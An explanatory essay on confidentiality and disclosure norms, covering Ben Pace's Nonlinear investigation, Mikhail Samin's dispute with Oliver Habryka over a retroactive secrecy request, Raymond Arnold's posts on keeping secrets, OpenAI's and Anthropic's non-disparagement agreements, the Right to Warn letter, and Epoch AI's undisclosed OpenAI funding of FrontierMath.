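Habryka's main argument for publishing on schedule was that a delay would expose the witnesses. While the founders knew the allegations and the public did not, they could contact a source's friends or employer, and the source would have nothing public to point to in response. He also worried about persuasion because, by his account, people who had meant to warn others about Sam Bankman-Fried had talked to Bankman-Fried first and lost their resolve. Habryka had kept quiet about his own concerns over FTX and considered this one of the worst mistakes of his career. He estimated that waiting another week would add about 40 hours of work, because it is hard to concentrate on anything else while people are pressing for changes to a post.

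Greenberg found this unconvincing because publishing sooner does not stop anyone from retaliating afterwards, and the founders had not talked Pace out of anything during the three-hour call. Greenberg thought another 20 hours spent reviewing evidence would be a small addition to the roughly 150 Pace had already worked. Pace said that most of what the founders offered to show him would not have changed his mind, since it was mainly about whether Alice was truthful and much of his evidence came from others. He promised to link to any response and correct errors.

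Many EA Forum users expected critics to show a draft to the organisation they were criticising. The practice's best-known advocate said he had not meant it to apply to allegations of mistreatment, or to cases where the critic did not trust the organisation to cooperate.

Pace could have reduced the danger to witnesses without giving up on accuracy. Because the contract, the messages about food and the pharmacy request were specific items, he could have asked for them with a deadline of a day or two and left out any claim he could not check by then. He could also have asked for the contract months earlier. That would have alerted the founders to his investigation, but Woods had guessed in March who was complaining. Nonlinear took three months to publish its full reply, which supports the worry that one week would have turned into several, but Pace could have corrected the sentence about vegan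 food without that 70,000-word document.

The extra evidence would probably have made his post less alarming without reversing its conclusions. Brennan, who had both sides' documents, still thought Nonlinear had given inexperienced people bad deals and shown very poor judgement. Brennan did not think the founders were evil or abusive, or that the movement should expel them completely.

### Anonymous accusers and a named organisation

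Pace did not think that former employees who criticise an organisation have a general right to anonymity. He made an exception for Alice and Chloe because he thought the founders had given them reason to expect retaliation. He said that revealing their names would be a serious escalation by Nonlinear.

The founders knew who Alice and Chloe were, so the pseudonyms did not stop them from answering particular allegations with contracts and messages. But Pace also quoted other interviewees without naming them. One felt the founders were "really bad and toxic people", and another said that Emerson Spartz considered himself a genius. The founders could not ask what either remark was based on, or tell whether the speaker had a grudge. Pace had good reason to protect these people, but he could have reported what they had seen and left out their general opinions of the founders' characters.

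Pseudonyms also deprive readers of information. Someone who had worked with Alice and found her truthful or unreliable would not know that the dispute concerned her. If she does make false accusations, as Nonlinear alleges, future employers and housemates could not identify her either. Nonlinear claimed to know of 28 people she had accused of abuse, but it kept her pseudonym and withheld most of the details that would let anyone check this.

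Nonlinear also published material about Alice's medical history and private life. It argued that if it only refuted her claims one at a time, readers would still think it must have done something to make her feel so bad, so it had to offer another explanation. It said it was horrified to have to do this and that Pace had left it no choice by refusing to look at its evidence.

Brennan considered the medical disclosure a completely unacceptable response to criticism. Nonlinear had bank records and messages that could show whether it paid an employee on time, which her medical history could not. Brennan also thought Nonlinear's treatment of the other accusations made little sense. If Alice had falsely accused dozens of people of serious wrongdoing, Nonlinear should have warned others openly and supplied evidence, whether or not she criticised it. It should not have published the claim if it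 could not support it.

The pseudonym gave Alice limited protection because the field is so small. People who already knew who she was learned private things about her, and everyone else read an accusation they could not investigate. Nonlinear could have shown the disputed messages to someone both sides trusted and asked that person to publish a judgement on her reliability without the private details.

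### Why Pace would not do it again

Pace wrote that he had spent far too long on the investigation and would probably not have started had he known how much time it would take. By the time he realised, he saw no way to share what he knew without finishing, and he did not want to let Alice and Chloe down. He thought he should perhaps have offered them a fixed number of hours at the start, and agreed to publish only if he believed the case by the end.

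He was also unsure how much to ask of them. Searching old messages for evidence was painful, so he went slowly, but he suspected a faster investigation might have let them move on sooner. Many of the people he interviewed were relieved to have someone to tell. After he published, more people came forward with complaints about the founders, which he decided not to investigate.

Pace said he wanted to get the accusations to a point where people could discuss them openly, and he felt he had done this when Chloe posted her own account. He remained uncertain how responsible the founders were. He could have forgiven much of what they had tried, including the travel and the informal finances, if they had made amends, but he could not accept their intimidating people into silence.

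In the comments under the closing notes, a reader objected that Pace had biased the investigation by trying to build a case strong enough to protect Alice and Chloe. Pace agreed that the process was biased against Nonlinear and said this would normally be unfair. He thought the threat of retaliation justified it, but acknowledged that he had made a fairly serious mistake if the fear was essentially groundless. He also said that if he had found the accusations false, he would probably have published a short note saying so, because the rumours were already hurting Nonlinear.

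He warned readers not to assume that there was now "a lifeguard on duty". He had no plans to do such work again, although he guessed it would be worthwhile for Lightcone to keep someone on it full time for about $800,000 a year. He also thought the Community Health team gave people a false sense of safety and that closing it would probably be an improvement.

One commenter proposed a permanent court for the community. Sceptics warned that abusive people might take it over and gain its authority, and that it could seem to work well until it faced an important case. A volunteer like Pace at least has no lasting power over anyone, but he also had no editor to overrule him on the publication date, and nobody was responsible for following up after he stopped.

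When TracingWoodgrains's critique appeared, Habryka replied that most of the claims it called false were true as far as he knew, and asked people to wait a week or two for Pace's answer. About a year and a half later, TracingWoodgrains added a note saying that Lightcone had never published that answer and that nothing learned since, in public or in private, had changed the critique's conclusions. Pace had promised to compare Nonlinear's evidence with his claims and correct any errors. Lightcone may have had other work to do, but without that comparison readers still do not know which of his conclusions Pace would defend.

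## Lightcone Infrastructure and requests for confidentiality made afterwards

Ben Pace spent months negotiating with frightened people over what he could repeat about Nonlinear. Often, though, someone mentions a plan casually in conversation, later realises it was sensitive, and can only ask the listener afterwards to keep it confidential. In November 2025, one such retroactive request led to a public quarrel over Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure.

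### What Samin told Habryka

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who had donated to Lightcone, described the episode in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025). He had gone to Lighthaven, the conference venue and hotel that Lightcone runs in Berkeley, to discuss a project that he, Habryka and a third party were all helping with. Samin has not publicly named the third party. Habryka disliked them and did not want them to gain power, but Samin later wrote that he had not realised how strained relations were. He told Habryka about some of the third party's plans, hoping that Habryka and the third party would talk and work together.

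Soon afterwards, Samin sent Habryka a Slack message asking him not to act on this information except to talk to the third party or coordinate with them. Samin expected him to agree quickly. According to Samin's revised post, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka replied seven days later, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works." Habryka added that he would not make the information public but would of course consider it in his plans. He wrote that people could ask him for confidentiality in advance, and that he would usually say no. By Samin's account, Habryka also said he had already told some people.

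### What the request meant

Samin says he was asking Habryka not to use the information against the third party, rather than to keep it confidential. He thought this was the smaller request, but Habryka thought it was much larger. Someone who keeps a secret can still use it in their plans, for example by launching a project before a rival does. As Habryka understood the promise, he could not make any plan that used the information against the third party's interests, even if he never told anyone.

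The messages partly support both of them. Samin's first message, taken literally, ruled out every use except coordination, which is more than he says he meant to rule out. When Habryka asked for clarification, Samin wrote that Habryka could consider the information in his plans "insofar as these considerations are not hurting their interests". Habryka reasonably took this as a limit on his planning. In the comments under the post, Samin said he would have been happy if Habryka had kept the information within his team from then on and not actively tried to use it against the third party. Habryka replied that he still would not know what he was promising, and asked whether he could put the fact in his private notes or in Lightcone's weekly memos.

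In the same comments, Habryka said that at most he might have told Samin the request was a burden, asked him to check first next time, and kept the matter private in return for a very small favour. Samin answered that this would have worked. He had not offered anything at the time because he thought Habryka objected to secrets on principle. Habryka had doubted that Samin would see the request as a burden.

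Samin had also expected Habryka to follow the norms of *planecrash*, a long work of web fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. In it, even enemies can safely share information with each other, because the listener will not use it to harm the teller. Habryka had not read it. Vaniver, a commenter who had, thought such an arrangement needs agreement beforehand and that people should rarely agree to it. But Jonathan Claybrough, a board member of two European AI safety organisations, did not find Samin's request surprising or unreasonable, provided Samin was asking for a reasonable effort and not perfect compliance. He thought "lol no" was a rude reply to a message that included "please".

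### Whether Habryka misused the information

Neither man says that Habryka harmed the third party. Samin wrote that, as far as he knew, Habryka had not had an opportunity to, and that he was criticising what Habryka would be willing to do. Habryka said he had treated the information as sensitive and did not think he had done anything with it that Samin would dislike, though he might share it if that later seemed more valuable. He had also talked to the third party, as Samin had wanted, and by Samin's account they talked for hours. This does not seem to have changed Habryka's opinion of them.

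They argued instead about an example from their private messages, in which Habryka had used invented details to show how the information might come up. In the example, a colleague wonders whether Lightcone should back a project before somebody else takes over that area of work, and Habryka mentions that the third party may be moving into it. The two discuss speeding up a post on why someone at the third party seems to lack integrity, and telling a member of CEA's Community Health team who might be looking into the same person.

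Samin saw this as using the information specifically to damage the third party. Habryka said that helping investigators judge the urgency of their work was nowhere near trying to harm someone, and that he would not give the information to just anyone who wished the third party ill. The example supports both descriptions. The Community Health team would want to know that the third party was about to become more influential if the doubts about them were sound, but if those doubts came from a personal dislike, the third party would suffer because Samin had tried to help.

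### The post and Samin's exclusion from Lighthaven

Samin published his post at the start of Inkhaven, a writing residency at Lighthaven. He said he did not want to learn to write better there and then use the skill against the organisers. Its other complaints included Habryka's willingness to rent the venue to AI companies at a high enough price. Within about a day, the post's score on LessWrong had fallen to −60.

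Habryka said that many of the claims were false and that the post felt like retaliation for disagreeing with Samin about secrets. He also objected that he was given only three hours on a Saturday night to comment on a draft. In 2023 Habryka had defended Pace's refusal to give Nonlinear's founders another week, arguing that a delay would put witnesses at risk. Samin had no such witnesses to protect, so he had less reason to hurry. Samin replied that he had read Habryka's comments and found the arguments invalid.

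In an undated addition to *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin wrote that he was now banned from Lighthaven and on a list that event organisers receive. He said the list also includes people whom it would be illegal to host because of restraining orders, while some open enemies of the community still attend events at Lighthaven. He wrote that he could understand being banned from someone's own events, but this ban also affected events that other people held at the venue, and he had to spend hours explaining it.

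Habryka does not give a reason for the ban in the comments under the post, but he writes there that dealing with Samin had not been fun, and that he did not want Samin to form more expectations of him and then get angry. A venue can avoid someone for that reason without punishing criticism. If Lightcone banned Samin because he had published the post, the ban was retaliation, even if the post was unfair. An organiser who sees Samin's name on the list without a reason cannot tell why he was banned, and may assume he did something much worse than quarrel over a Slack message.

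### Habryka's rule

Habryka stated his policy in reply to Samin. If someone asks him to keep something secret after telling him, he will promise to do so if he would have agreed to the request in advance. If he would have refused, the person can offer him something to make up for the burden of keeping the secret. If they offer nothing, he will use his judgement and make no strong promise. He will broadly respect their wishes where the burden is small, or offer a weaker commitment, such as not posting about the matter online but still discussing it with his team or his partner.

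Habryka's rule is meant to stop people from exploiting him. If a listener would refuse certain terms before hearing a secret but always agreed to them afterwards, people who expected a refusal would do better to tell him first and ask later. Under the rule, they gain nothing from this. Simon Lermen, another commenter, pointed out that keeping a secret can force someone to lie or make it awkward to deal with other people, and asked why anyone should have to accept that retroactively.

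One difficulty is that only Habryka knows what he would have agreed to, and he decides this after learning how useful the information is. His statements also seem at first to conflict. He told Samin that he usually refuses to agree to confidentiality in advance, but told readers that he almost always honours a later request if someone explains that the information is sensitive. He may mean that he is usually discreet but seldom promises to be. Pace, his colleague at Lightcone, confirmed that Habryka keeps many secrets from him, including some that nobody had explicitly asked Habryka to keep.

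A newcomer would not know any of this. Samin said that Habryka never described the procedure in almost 2,000 words of messages. Habryka replied that he had mentioned parts of it, but agreed that he had not explained all of it. If Habryka had told Samin the rule before they talked, Samin could have kept the plans to himself.

Joern Stoehler, a commenter, was now slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka, because he might blurt something out and have no easy way to undo the mistake. He suggested that listeners should usually agree to requests for confidentiality made afterwards, and that the person who slipped up should compensate them. Habryka was more concerned that people underestimate what they ask of a listener. He believes that limits on sharing information caused most of the major failures around him in recent years, and he wants it to be normal to refuse such requests.

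### Secrets that protect plans and secrets that hide wrongdoing

Samin agreed with Habryka that people should be able to expose bad conduct. He argued that a listener may pass on secrets that people keep to hide their own wrongdoing, but should not reveal, even to allies, secret plans that others could spoil if they knew of them early. He said the third party's plans contained nothing anyone could blow the whistle on.

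According to Samin, however, Habryka wrote in their messages that he would never accept information about the third party "being sketchy" if he could use it only for that party's benefit. Samin thought "sketchy" was the wrong word for an idea that Habryka would have been happy for others to pursue. The two would have had to agree on which kind of secret this was before the distinction could settle anything.

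A secret can also change from one kind to the other. Suppose a nonprofit's employee tells a friend at another organisation that the nonprofit will spend $200,000 on a London office in the spring. The next day the employee asks the friend not to repeat it, because the rest of the staff don't know yet. A month later the friend reads that the nonprofit's only large grant that year was $200,000 for testing AI models. The plan now looks like evidence that the director is misusing the grant.

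Under Habryka's rule, the friend first asks whether they would have agreed to hear this in confidence. It sounded like ordinary office news, so they probably would have, and they promise to keep it secret. The rule doesn't cover secrets that turn out to be worse than they sounded, and the friend may now feel bound to protect the director. If they had refused to promise, they could use their judgement and tell the funder. In this case, the rule leaves the friend freer to disclose a secret they would have refused to hear in confidence than one that seemed harmless.

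Samin's distinction works better with the new evidence, because it lets the friend report wrongdoing whatever they promised about the plan. But the friend has to decide that it is wrongdoing, and the funder may have approved the change. The friend could ask the funder whether the grant may pay for an office, without telling the nonprofit's staff or other organisations. Samin's original request, taken literally, would have forbidden even that question. It would have been simpler if the friend had said, when making the promise, that it did not cover misconduct.

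### What Arnold asks before accepting a secret

Raymond Arnold, a Lightcone employee who writes as Raemon, had been working on this problem for years. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Privacy / Confidentiality / Secrecy*, includes two by him from July 2020 and one from December 2021. Habryka recommended the first of these to readers during the dispute with Samin.

Arnold complained in that post that people assume anyone can keep a secret with little effort. He had leaked at least one important piece of private information himself and had to practise keeping quiet. He wrote that organisations promise confidentiality to people who report problems, but that he knew of some that had never checked whether the staff they hired could provide it. He thought this mattered especially around effective altruist grantmaking, where a casual remark about a friend can affect whether the friend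 gets a grant.

People also mean different things by a secret. Some expect the listener never to repeat it, while others only want it not to spread far, which Arnold compared to keeping a disease's reproduction number below one. If each person who hears a secret tells an average of 0.5 others, it eventually reaches about two people (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...). If each tells 0.9 others, it reaches about ten, and in a field this small those ten could include everyone the teller was worried about.

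In the second post, Arnold listed questions the listener can ask beforehand: whether the matter is important at all, who must not find out, how long the secret has to last, and whether the teller wants a promise or only a reasonable effort. He does not promise by default, because people who casually make promises they cannot keep weaken everyone's trust in promises. Secrets are much easier to keep when they have a time limit. Samin could have asked Habryka to stay quiet only until the third party announced its plans, which Habryka might have found easier to accept.

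Arnold also described two ways of thinking about private information. Some people treat it as property they lend to a listener, who may use it only in ways the owner would approve of. Others worry mainly about whether the listener will use good judgement. Samin's request fits the first view, since he wanted to control what Habryka used the information for. Habryka offered only his judgement, and Samin had little reason to trust it about the third party.

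### Dave and the escape clause

The third post concerned someone Arnold called Dave, who had asked him to keep certain things confidential, and Arnold had agreed. Other people had also made promises to Dave, so they could not tell each other how he treated them. Arnold had met a couple of people who pushed for confidentiality in this way, and he thought it had made a whole community slower to notice the harm those people were doing.

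Arnold published few details because more would have broken further commitments to Dave and to another person in the story, whom he called Carla. Readers therefore have only his word that Dave manipulated anyone. One reader saw no abuse in what Arnold described and asked what he meant by manipulation. Arnold admitted that manipulation was hard to define, partly because manipulative people make it hard to pin down.

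Arnold now adds an escape clause to every promise of privacy. If he comes to believe that the person confiding in him is manipulating and harming people, he may reveal some of what they told him, in as controlled and honourable a way as he can. He tries to discuss this before hearing an important secret, so the other person can decide whether to go on. The clause would have let him talk to Dave's other listeners. It might not cover the London office, where a director may have misled a funder without manipulating anyone in the usual sense. A promise about an organisation's affairs would therefore need a broader exception.

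The clause also depends heavily on Arnold's judgement. Another commenter preferred the American Bar Association's model rule, which lets lawyers reveal a client's confidences to prevent the client from using their services to commit a crime or fraud that would seriously damage someone's finances. That rule is easier to apply because it describes particular conduct, but it would leave out much mistreatment that is legal.

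When Arnold takes on a serious secret, he almost always keeps the right to discuss it with one trusted person. This confidant can tell him whether he is overreacting or being used. If two of Dave's listeners had chosen the same confidant, that person might also have noticed the pattern. This is more likely in a small field, but the confidant is also more likely to be Dave's friend or to need his help with a grant. The listener can reduce this risk by naming the confidant before agreeing to hear the secret, so that the teller can object.

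### People who need a firm promise

An escape clause can deter the people who most need to talk. One commenter under the third post noted that priests and therapists do real good by keeping secrets, sometimes even when this allows harm in the short term. Some people wrongly fear that they have done something terrible, and will not speak without a strong guarantee of confidentiality. The commenter said these people often include victims of abuse who have learned to blame themselves. Such a victim may well stop talking once she hears that her listener could reveal what she says after deciding that she is harming people. The commenter added that she can be very hard to tell apart from someone like Dave.

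Another participant answered that therapists are trained and somewhat removed from their clients' social lives, whereas a friend in the same office is neither, and may be one of the people the speaker is harming. The participant had gradually realised that some people who confessed to manipulating others were manipulating their listener too.

Secrecy can also harm victims. A commenter described someone who had left an abusive relationship and later got back in touch with the abuser, who asked them to keep the contact private. Because their friends did not know, the friends could not step in. That secret benefited the abuser, whereas a victim's request for secrecy usually protects the victim. A listener could therefore promise a victim not to reveal her name or story without her consent, and still refuse to promise anything to the person she accuses. When a listener cannot tell whether the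 speaker is the victim or the abuser, it may be best to promise little and help the speaker find a therapist or lawyer, whose duty of confidentiality is much stronger than a friend's.

### Acting on what one would have found out anyway

A secret can also leave its holder less free than someone who never heard it. Suppose a programme manager learns in confidence that an instructor humiliates trainees. A month later, two trainees leave his group without giving a reason. If nobody had told her, she might have become suspicious and asked them why. Now she can't tell whether she would have thought to ask without the secret. If she asks, the person who confided in her may feel betrayed, and if she doesn't, the trainees are worse off than if she had never been told.

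One commenter argued that keeping such a secret properly means pretending not to have drawn any conclusions from it, which few people can do well. Habryka made a similar objection to Samin, saying that he could decline to tell people about the third party's plans but could not ignore them when making his own.

Claybrough suggested that someone who later gets the same information from another source is more or less released from the first obligation, as long as nobody abuses this. A listener who wants to be free of a promise can go looking for a second source and then claim to have found it by chance. The programme manager could avoid much of the difficulty by saying at the start that she will not repeat what she hears, but will follow up anything she sees for herself or hears from someone else. She could also speak to every trainee who leaves the programme, whichever group they were in, so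 that her questions would not reveal that anyone had complained.

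## Contracts that forbid disclosure: OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI

Oliver Habryka could refuse Mikhail Samin's request without losing any money, but until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI who refused to promise silence risked losing most of what the company had paid them. Anthropic also asked some departing staff to sign secret agreements not to criticise it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, signed a contract that stopped it from naming OpenAI as the funder of a mathematics test.

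### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI paid many employees more in equity, a stake in the company, than in salary. Equity vests in stages, meaning that employees come to own it as they spend time in the job, and people generally assume that an employer can't take back vested equity. Employees of a public company such as Google can sell their vested shares on the stock market, but OpenAI was private, so its employees could sell only when it organised a sale, called a tender offer.

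When employees joined OpenAI, they signed papers requiring them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity, including vested equity. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past events. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story at Vox, wrote that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had thought much about this clause.

When someone left, OpenAI sent them a much longer contract that combined the release with a non-disparagement agreement and a confidentiality clause covering the contract itself. According to a passage from Piper's first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, former employees could not criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke it. They could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms.

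Some people had far less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. Business Insider, summarising the Vox documents, reported that OpenAI pushed back when at least two employees asked for more time. One wanted another week, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. That left little time to find a lawyer to advise on a lifelong promise that could be worth millions of dollars.

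One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. The founding documents of the company that held the equity also allowed OpenAI to choose who could sell and to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

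One reader of the contract's published text thought departing employees might have been able to avoid the ban on criticism. The papers they signed on joining seemed to require only a general release, so they could perhaps have had a lawyer write one without the ban and sent that instead. But few people would have thought of this within a week, and fewer would have risked their savings on it.

Many severance packages offer extra money in return for silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which people had already earned, if they did not agree to stay silent. An employment lawyer told Vox that this threat was "egregious and unusual".

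### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022, where he forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling colleagues he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit contract. In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) gives approximately $2 million. Both figures are estimates, because a private company's shares have no daily market price.

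On LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, giving it up would have left them with about $300,000. He said they were doing fine, and that he was not sure the sacrifice was worth it. He had wanted to be able to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would say.

He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He could say that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but he could not reveal the company's confidential information to explain why.

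One LessWrong user proposed that funders repay part of his loss, to reward him and encourage others to refuse. Another thought that signing a non-disclosure agreement with a major AI company, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably disqualify someone from leading an AI safety organisation. A third replied that he had signed non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and that these were ordinary. He objected to secret non-disparagement agreements, which he thought should disqualify people from any role where others might take their silence as a good sign.

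This narrower standard makes more sense, because someone who has promised to keep technical secrets can still criticise the company. But nobody can apply the standard while the agreements stay secret, and it would penalise people who signed because they could not afford to lose their savings.

### What OpenAI gave up

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the documents, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. A person close to the company had told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused, so OpenAI may never have needed to carry out the threat.

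Vox then published the documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that spelled out the threat, and Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, though the language had been standard since 2019. Altman may have signed without reading closely. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025).

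On 23 May OpenAI told each of its former employees in a memo, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles reported, that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the clauses against recruiting its staff, and would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

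The release covered most former employees, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The exception makes some sense, because releasing only one side would leave the other bound. But senior people, who may know the most, are also the most likely to have negotiated such terms.

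The memo left the ordinary duty of confidentiality in place and did not settle who could sell their equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Piper wanted a firmer promise that OpenAI would never exclude someone from a sale for criticising the company or refusing to sign.

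### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that governments could not yet oversee AI companies effectively, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They said ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

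The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
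4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an anonymous channel first if an adequate one exists. Until such a channel exists, they wanted employees to stay free to report concerns to the public. They did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. A company could fear that if it investigated and rejected an employee's concern, the employee would say the channel had failed and publish something dangerous. But if the company alone decides, it can keep anything embarrassing from the public.

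The letter contained few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the New York Times story about the group. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Platformer suggested, plausibly, that the signatories' agreements might explain why they disclosed so little, but secrecy is not evidence that there was something worse to disclose.

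OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that rigorous debate was crucial, and that employees could already raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous hotline. The signatories' lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, called employees "an important line of safety defence". He had also advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They wrote to its chair about the complaint on 1 July. The letter was on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

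The whistleblowers objected to more than the exit contract. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported their allegations that OpenAI made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the agreements threatened employees with prosecution under trade secret laws.

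If the consent rule worked as the whistleblowers described, an employee who suspected fraud would have had to tell OpenAI before telling the government. That would have identified the employee and given managers time to prepare. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to obtain every OpenAI employment, severance and investor agreement with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to tell past and present staff that they could report violations anonymously.

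OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Removing those terms does not address the alleged consent rule. The Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements in August. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since the start of 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how many times OpenAI had agreed. This was a good way to test the allegation, because records of requests would show that employees thought they needed consent. However, an absence of requests could also mean that nobody had dared to make one.

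### Anthropic's severance agreements

Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start it, and many people in AI safety considered it the more careful company. A few weeks after the "Right to Warn" letter, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was confident of this from private information he could not share. He did not know of any case in which Anthropic had threatened to withhold vested equity. He used "employees" to cover both current and former staff, so that readers could not narrow down his sources.

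One former employee replied that he was under no such agreement. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo could say the same, since he had been offered one and refused it. The former employee then said that Anthropic had never offered him one. This suggested that Anthropic did not ask everyone to sign, though it did not show how many people had signed.

In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company that it had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to see that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements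 against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, asked whether the company would still enforce the agreements on every other subject. McCandlish had expressed regret that some agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal them, but Nanda wrote that his own had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. He later added that Anthropic had released him from the whole agreement. When he signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, he was under a secret agreement of the kind the letter opposed, and readers could not have known this.

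The waiver McCandlish described was narrower than the release OpenAI had given most of its former staff. It covered safety concerns, so it would protect a former employee who said that Anthropic had ignored a dangerous test result. It might not protect one who said that a manager bullied people or that the company had misled customers, unless they could present the complaint as a safety concern. A comment on LessWrong is also a weaker guarantee than a signed letter to each person, and former employees who do not read the site could easily miss it.

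Commenters disagreed about how bad the practice was. One thought Anthropic should do better, but that several things made OpenAI's case worse, including its threat to take something employees already owned. He could see why an employer might pay a dismissed worker not to complain publicly about the dismissal. A narrower contract could do this while still letting the worker say they had signed it and object years later if the company did something wrong. Another commenter could accept some non-disparagement terms but saw no reasonable case for keeping them secret.

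In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules under which it tests and releases its models. Any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. This commitment was firmer than McCandlish's comment and also applied to future agreements. Anthropic could still pay for silence on other subjects, but a funder or reporter could at least ask former employees whether they had signed such a clause.

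### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI depends on people trusting its measurements. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new, very difficult mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support in creating the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

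In January 2025 a pseudonymous LessWrong user pointed out the change. The user wrote that many of the mathematicians, and probably some of the paper's named authors, had not known who was paying. The user also believed that most of the mathematicians had the impression that only Epoch would hold the problems and run the test. Epoch had asked contributors to sign non-disclosure agreements and to avoid discussing the problems by email or in shared online documents, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the mathematics.

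Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing either the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the dataset. Epoch got permission to disclose the partnership only around the launch of o3. It had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was helping to pay, and had not named the company. Besiroglu said this was a mistake and that Epoch should have refused any contract that did not let it be open with contributors.

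The secrecy terms prevented the mathematicians from making an informed choice. Some might have declined to help a frontier developer improve its models, and others might have asked for more money. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know that OpenAI would have access other companies lacked, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part had they known. OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the secrecy, such as not wanting competitors to know what it was measuring.

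Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch had accepted a written duty to conceal its funder without getting in writing the promise that protected the value of its benchmark. OpenAI had good reason to keep the promise, since its own researchers would learn little from testing a model on problems it had been trained on. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

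Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions for all but about 50, whose solutions Epoch would withhold. These 50 allow a partial check. If a model solves 25% of the problems its developer has seen, it should solve 12 or 13 out of 50 equally difficult ones whose answers the developer has not seen, though the number would usually vary by chance between about 7 and 18. Solving only two would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but solving nine would prove very little.

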